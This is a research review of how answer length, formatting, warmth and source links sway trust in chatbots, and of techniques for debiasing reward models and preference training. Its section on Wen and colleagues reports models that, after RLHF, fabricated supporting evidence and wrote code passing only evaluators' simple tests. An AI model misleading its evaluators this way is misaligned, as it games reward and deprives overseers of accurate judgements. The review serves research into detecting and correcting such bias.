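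Small differences in length may not matter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warmth and personalisation in chatbots, tailored answers were 21 words longer than the others. Neither length nor readability predicted how much the chatbot persuaded people, but both changed with the tailoring, so the analysis can't isolate their effects.

### Layout and links

None of these experiments varied layout alone. The LinkedIn rewrites added paragraphs, punctuation and line breaks along with new words, so the new words could have hidden or exaggerated any effect of the layout. Voters in chatbot arenas tend to choose answers with more bold type, but people can prefer an answer without believing it.

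The closest evidence concerns links to sources, a visible feature of well-presented answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding reference links made people trust AI search results more and made them more willing to share them. The increase was about the same when the links were broken or invented, even though such links gave no support for the answer.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, compared trust with quality more directly. They showed people two answers to the same query, one objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy. People did not always choose the better one. Naming sources had the strongest positive effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when the question was subjective, which is sensible because a source can settle a factual question more easily.

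Links and source names imply that an answer is backed by evidence, while headings and bullet points do not. These studies therefore provide little evidence on whether people would believe a false answer more readily if it were divided into neat sections. A randomised trial of formatting in a chatbot arena could test this if voters also rated how likely each answer was to be correct.

People can also trust AI too little. Li and Aral presented identical information as either an AI answer or ordinary search results, and people trusted it less on average when they thought AI had produced it. A long or polished answer might sometimes bring a sceptical reader's trust closer to the level the answer warrants.

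### Wordy and well-written programming answers

An early study of ChatGPT suggests that fluent writing can distract readers from mistakes. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The study compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers. ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information 52% of the time and were wordier than the human ones 77% of the time.

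Twelve programmers then compared answers from the two sources. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time. When asked why they had chosen some incorrect answers, they mentioned that those answers were comprehensive and well expressed.

These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test short or clumsy versions of the same wrong answers. Programmers might have missed just as many errors in plainer text, because a mistake in code can be hard to see however it's described. They also preferred the human answers most of the time and rated them higher for correctness and quality, so good writing usually didn't make up for poor content.

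The error rate comes from a 2023 model. Newer models make fewer programming mistakes, and the same level of trust becomes more reasonable as models improve. But the remaining mistakes could be subtler, and people used to correct answers may look less carefully for them.

### Chatty and warm answers

Tone can increase trust even when the content is absurd. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list, and the chatbot replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One reply claimed that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

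People who received the more conversational replies found the false information in them more credible. Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that a reply written for someone's exact question seems tailored to them. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because more conversational replies can also be longer.

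Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to check it, some had to click the button before continuing, and some had neither. Trust fell only among those who clicked the button, and the warning icon alone did not lower it.

When the button is optional, people who click it may already be suspicious, so the lower trust in these results may be partly a cause of the click rather than an effect of it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, and that the decision depended on the user's characteristics. An optional check may therefore be least useful to the people who most need it. A required check reaches everyone but slows down people who asked a trivial question.

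Yazan and colleagues also found that a warm chatbot made people more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. Politeness may work differently. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers when it was polite. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can be polite without being affectionate or chatty, but they suggest that not every pleasant feature of an answer causes misplaced trust.

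### Evaluators misled after RLHF

If people reward answers that merely look right, training a model on their choices could make it better at producing such answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing people's judgements of a model's work before and after RLHF.

In one task, a version of Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, which they could test on their own cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

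Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF |
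|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF barely improved models' accuracy but made people approve their work more often. When a model was trained with a reward based on verdicts about similar arguments, evaluators misjudged its answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. To check whether wrong answers had become more convincing, the researchers looked only at questions that model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards.

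The time limits made the evaluators' job harder, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. They also made the experiment more realistic, because people who label preference data or use a chatbot at work rarely take the time to check every claim. Both models were small even for 2024, and the results don't establish how often a current chatbot would mislead its users in this way.

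The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model's code became less readable after RLHF, yet people approved it more often because it passed the simple tests they ran. Length and layout were not the main methods in either case, so a reward that ignored both could still teach a model to make wrong answers convincing.

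## How can training be made to ignore length and layout?

Developers can change the preference data, the reward model or the training objective. Methods of all three kinds have weakened the link between length and reward, and some need almost no extra computation. It is hard to remove only the part of the preference that answer quality doesn't justify. In a 2026 test, the same correction removed one reward model's bias but made another score plainer answers higher. Many of the methods date from 2024, and researchers have retested only some of them on newer reward models.

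### Pairs that differ in one feature

One way to stop a reward model from using length as a shortcut is to add training pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong result. Researchers call these counterfactual pairs because they show how an answer would look with one feature changed.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses such pairs to diagnose the bias before trying to repair it. It covers length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. Rewriting also changes an answer in incidental ways, so the model then rewrote the new version without the feature, and the test compares the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The study reports two measures:

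skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority's

Suppose a reward model picks the wordier version in 60 of 100 pairs and people pick it in 50. The skews of 60% and 50% are close, but the miscalibration could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on how often both chose the wordier version in the same pairs.

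The four reward models in the study disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. The preference for structure was less worrying, because people preferred the structured versions about as often.

To correct the bias, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature that caused it and had GPT-4o add that feature to the rejected answer, keeping the chosen answer as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. This requires rewriting a large batch of answers and doing another round of training.

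Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, hardly changed. But nearly all of the improvement came from lower miscalibration for vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points for length and rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure.

The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the reward models' preferences on structure had already matched people's. That explanation is likely, because the added feature always appears in the losing answer of each new pair, so a reward model can learn to treat lists as a fault instead of ignoring them.

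Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used rewriting to find the pairs that length had decided. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A to B's length while keeping its meaning, for example by cutting filler. If the reward model now prefers B, its preference has flipped, which suggests that A had won because of its length. Kim and colleagues repeat this with several versions of both answers and calculate:

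flip ratio = flipped preferences / all comparisons with rewritten versions

If 7 of 10 comparisons flip, the ratio is 0.7. Kim and colleagues treat a pair as length-biased if its ratio is above 0.5, which was true of 47% of the 49,861 pairs they tested.

Each biased pair then gives two kinds of training example. In one, B beats the shortened version of A, which is as long as B. In the other, A beats a version of itself that has the same length but worse content, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini removed details or changed facts. The reward model can therefore learn from differences other than length.

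This kind of training takes a lot of data. Kim and colleagues expanded 50,000 original pairs into about 945,000 rewritten ones and kept 412,286 training examples. They also tried training only a small set of added parameters, which takes less computation, but it did not reduce the bias.

On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model matched people's choices 25% of the time, and the fully retrained one 49%. That is a large improvement, but random guessing would score 50%. The retrained model also scored only 50.6% on RewardBench, up from 48.6%. Retraining apparently stopped the model from favoring longer answers without improving its ability to judge quality much.

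The retrained reward model did better when used to train a policy. That policy won 32.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 28.5% for the policy trained with the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. It is unclear how a reward model that did no better than guessing on RewardBench produced this improvement. It may be better at distinguishing between a policy's own answers than between the benchmark's pairs.

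The method also depends on how well the reward model compares responses of equal length, because Kim and colleagues discarded the original human labels and used the model's choices to find the flips. If shortening A removes something useful, or the model misjudges B, the error becomes a training example.

### A second score to absorb length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the preference data alone and changed the reward model. Their version has a final layer that outputs two numbers, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. During training, the sum of the two has to predict people's choices:

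P(A beats B) = sigmoid([r_Q(A) + r_L(A)] − [r_Q(B) + r_L(B)])

An additional loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, separates the scores:

length loss = |correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length

The lowest possible value is −1, reached only when r_Q has no correlation with length and r_L correlates perfectly with it. Another term pushes the weights for the two scores towards right angles, so that the scores depend on different information. After training the reward model, the developer discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

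Suppose a short answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for length, while a long one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 1.7, so the full model predicts that people will choose the long answer about 62% of the time. The policy is trained only on the quality scores, which favour the short answer.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model based on Vicuna-7B, a chatbot from 2023, on 22,065 comparisons. The correlation between its quality score and length was −0.03. Its accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. This is a small loss, especially as people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The method needs no extra data and barely increases the size of the model, but the developer has to train the reward model this way from the start.

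ODIN still usually preferred the longer of two answers to the same question, although the correlation between its scores and length was near zero. It agreed with people in 82.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the longer answer and 45.4% of those where they had chosen the shorter one. For the ordinary reward model, the figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, these results imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78%. The correlation can be near zero despite this preference because it pools answers to different questions.

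Eight students compared answers from policies trained with ODIN and policies trained with an ordinary reward minus a length penalty, and they preferred ODIN's at similar lengths. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, the results were mixed. The reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 46% of the pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, but the policy won only 11% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

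*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also modifies reward model training, adding a regularisation term that discourages reliance on length. Stronger regularisation made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. The resulting policies performed better than ones trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer who already has a reward model can leave it unchanged and adjust its output. The simplest adjustment subtracts a fixed amount for every token or character:

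corrected reward = reward − α × length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimated the deduction from the scores themselves. They assume that each reward is the sum of two parts:

reward = quality + bias(length)

The method estimates length bias by local regression on a large pool of scored answers. To estimate the bias at 400 tokens, for example, it fits a line to the rewards of answers near that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. Repeating this at every length produces a curve that can rise steeply in one place and flatten in another. The corrected reward is an answer's original reward minus the height of the curve at that answer's length.

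The two corrections can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a reward model has scored four answers to one question, and the penalty is 0.002 per token. The "typical reward" is the height of the curve that local regression has fitted to a larger pool:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | After the token penalty | Typical reward at this length | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
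| B | 200 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | +0.3 |
| C | 400 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | +0.1 |
| D | 800 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | +0.4 |

The original order is D, C, B, A. The penalty changes it to C, B, D, A, and calibration changes it to D, B, C, A. The penalty lowers D's score twice as much as C's because D is twice as long. Calibration deducts almost the same amount from both because this reward model scores 800-token answers barely higher than 400-token ones.

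The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. If another reward model gave the same answers 10, 22, 28 and 32, a penalty of 0.002 per token would leave the original order intact. Calibration would still put D first and B second, because the typical rewards would also be ten times larger. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when a penalty of 0.001 per character did nothing useful for one reward model and made another less accurate.

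Calibration needs no new labels or training and very little computation. Huang and colleagues processed 300,000 scored answers in 30 seconds on one ordinary processor. Across 33 reward models, calibration lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty lowered it to 0.21. Applying the penalty and then calibration raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points. The method also works for layout, and calibrating for the number of lists in an answer raised the scores by 1.86 points.

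Calibration assumes that length and quality are unrelated, as do the statistical corrections for LLM judges that Xu and colleagues examined. If the longer answers in the pool really are better, calibration also removes some of the score they received for quality.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also allows for a curved relationship between length and reward, but uses a small additional model to learn the curve. When the method was used to label data for DPO, the chosen and rejected answers differed less in length than they did with the alternatives.

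### Editing the reward model

Some methods change the calculations inside a trained reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduced CIRM, which overrides selected neurons (internal values the model computes) while the model scores an answer.

CIRM deals with five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the question. It works as follows:

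1. Run 500 examples through the reward model, recording the value of each neuron and the amount of each feature.
2. For each feature, select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations.
3. When scoring a new answer, replace the value of every selected neuron with its median over the examples.

If m* stands for those medians, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A, m*) − r(B, m*))

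The selected neurons now have the same values for both answers, so any difference in reward must come from the rest of the network. The method requires no retraining, only a search for how many neurons to replace.

Shinoda and colleagues applied CIRM to two reward models from 2024, FsfairX and the smaller GRM, and retested the fixed penalty and local regression on the same models. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on RM-Bench, where the better answer is the more polished one in easy pairs and the less polished one in hard pairs.

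| Correction | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard | FsfairX, overall | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | GRM, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| Local regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Local regression worked well on GRM, which became about equally accurate whether or not the better answer was the polished one. It overcorrected FsfairX, which went from favouring polished answers to favouring plain ones, so that model's overall accuracy did not improve.

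CIRM avoided overcorrecting, which Shinoda and colleagues present as its main advantage. With FsfairX, however, this seems to be because it corrected very little. When FsfairX labelled preference data, it chose the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs without CIRM and 63.4% with it. With GRM, CIRM reduced that share from 54.9% to 51.7%. The difference may be due to the number of neurons the search had selected, which was about 1,900 in FsfairX and 21,500 in GRM.

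Shinoda and colleagues also used each version of FsfairX to label data for DPO and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on it. CIRM raised the policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 49.7% to 51.2% and left the length of its answers almost unchanged. The fixed penalty and local regression shortened the answers by about a fifth but lowered the win rate to about 47%. Their length-controlled win rates were higher than CIRM's (43% to 44%, against 39.5%), so which method ranks best depends on whether the evaluation controls for length.

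*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the final layer of the reward model, which multiplies the model's internal representation of an answer by a list of weights, w, to produce the reward. The method first trains a small network to recognise attributes such as length, formatting and confidence in that representation. For length, the network learns from differences in word count and from answers that a model has lengthened or shortened.

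The next step finds the direction, C, in which the representation tends to move as the attribute increases. The method then removes some of the weight along that direction:

new w = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

Suppose the representation has two dimensions, w is (3, 4) and C is (1, 0). With λ = 1 the new weights are (0, 4), so moving along C no longer affects the reward. With λ = 0.5 they are (1.5, 4), and half of the effect remains. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount.

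For each new dataset, the method then selects up to four attributes to correct, choosing those that are most closely related to the rewards and whose correction changes the scores most. The selection requires answers and their scores but no labels showing which answer is better. About 100 examples are usually enough to select the same attributes as with the full dataset.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models. The newest, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, also shows how well methods based on training data work on a more recent model. One of these follows RRM, a 2025 method that adds randomised pairs of answers. The other trains on rewritten pairs, much as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does. The table shows the accuracy of the newest model in percent:

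| Method | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| Training based on RRM | 65.3 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
| Training on rewritten pairs | 61.4 | 26.5 | 76.0 |
| BiasReducer | 66.9 | 39.7 | 75.6 |

Both kinds of training still helped, and the RRM version did best on one of the three tests. But a model biased against polished answers, as FsfairX was after local regression, would also do well on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, and probably on Arena-StyleConflict, where style and preference conflict in every pair. Without results on the easy pairs, we can't tell whether some of these gains come from overcorrection.

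The policy experiments are more reassuring. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before reinforcement learning. After Liu and colleagues trained it, they averaged 331 words with the unedited reward model and 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, rated the shorter answers slightly higher for quality (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). Llama-3.2-3B's answers averaged 318 words with the unedited reward model and 291 with the edited one, with practically the same quality. Both experiments used an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B.

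Newer reward models may need less correction for length. *One Bias After Another*, which tests another internal edit called probe nulling, notes that developers had trained some of the reward models it uses to have no length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting a single feature can also shift the optimisation pressure to another.

### Changing the training objective

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model whose scores a developer could correct during training. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore built the length penalty into the DPO formula. They subtracted α × length from the reward that RLHF tries to raise. Solving for the best policy and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

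P(W beats L) = sigmoid(β log[π(W) / π₀(W)] − β log[π(L) / π₀(L)] + α × (length of W − length of L))

W is the answer people chose and L is the one they rejected. π is an answer's probability under the policy, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model.

The length term accounts for part of a longer answer's win, which leaves less for the policy to learn from that pair, even though the plus sign in front of the term may seem to favour long answers. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero. Suppose α is 0.01. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the formula already gives it a sigmoid(1) chance of winning, or 73%, and the size of the update depends on the remaining 27%. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, its chance is 27%, and the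 update depends on the remaining 73%. Ordinary DPO would use 50% in both cases.

Park and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In their dialogue data, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. Despite this small difference, ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's answers.

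At equal average length, the penalised policies had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The ordinary policies in this comparison were that short only because a large β kept them close to the starting model. When β was the same, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. The penalty therefore lets a policy learn more from the preference data without becoming long-winded. It adds almost no computation, but the developer has to choose α.

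Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the starting model from the formula and divided by length:

reward = (β / length) × log π(answer)

P(W beats L) = sigmoid(reward(W) − reward(L) − γ)

The margin γ requires the chosen answer to win by a certain amount. Dividing by length is necessary because an answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, and no term in the sum is positive, so each added token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Suppose a 10-token answer averages −1 per token and a 20-token answer averages −0.8. The totals are −10 and −16, so the longer answer scores lower even though its tokens are more likely on average. If people preferred the longer answer, training on the totals would have to greatly inflate its probability to put it ahead. Training on the averages avoids this because the longer answer is already ahead.

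SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 17.4% for Park and colleagues' version of DPO. When Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's division by length, the rate fell to 11.9% and the model produced long, repetitive text. The correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it. Training without the starting model also took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory.

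With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though, answers after SimPO were almost exactly as long as after DPO. Dividing by length corrects a distortion in how the formula adds up probabilities but leaves the preference data unchanged, so if people chose padded answers, SimPO still makes padding more likely. It also has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge could in principle let the model exploit the objective and produce worse text.

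*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes DPO in another way, by separating the effect of verbosity from the rest of an answer's probability. It reports better results than earlier methods, with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

The 2026 studies by Shinoda and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues retested score corrections and training on altered data, but not ODIN or any of these objectives. The evidence for the objectives therefore comes from models from 2024 and earlier. The objectives could affect current models differently, because these often go through several kinds of training after the preference stage.
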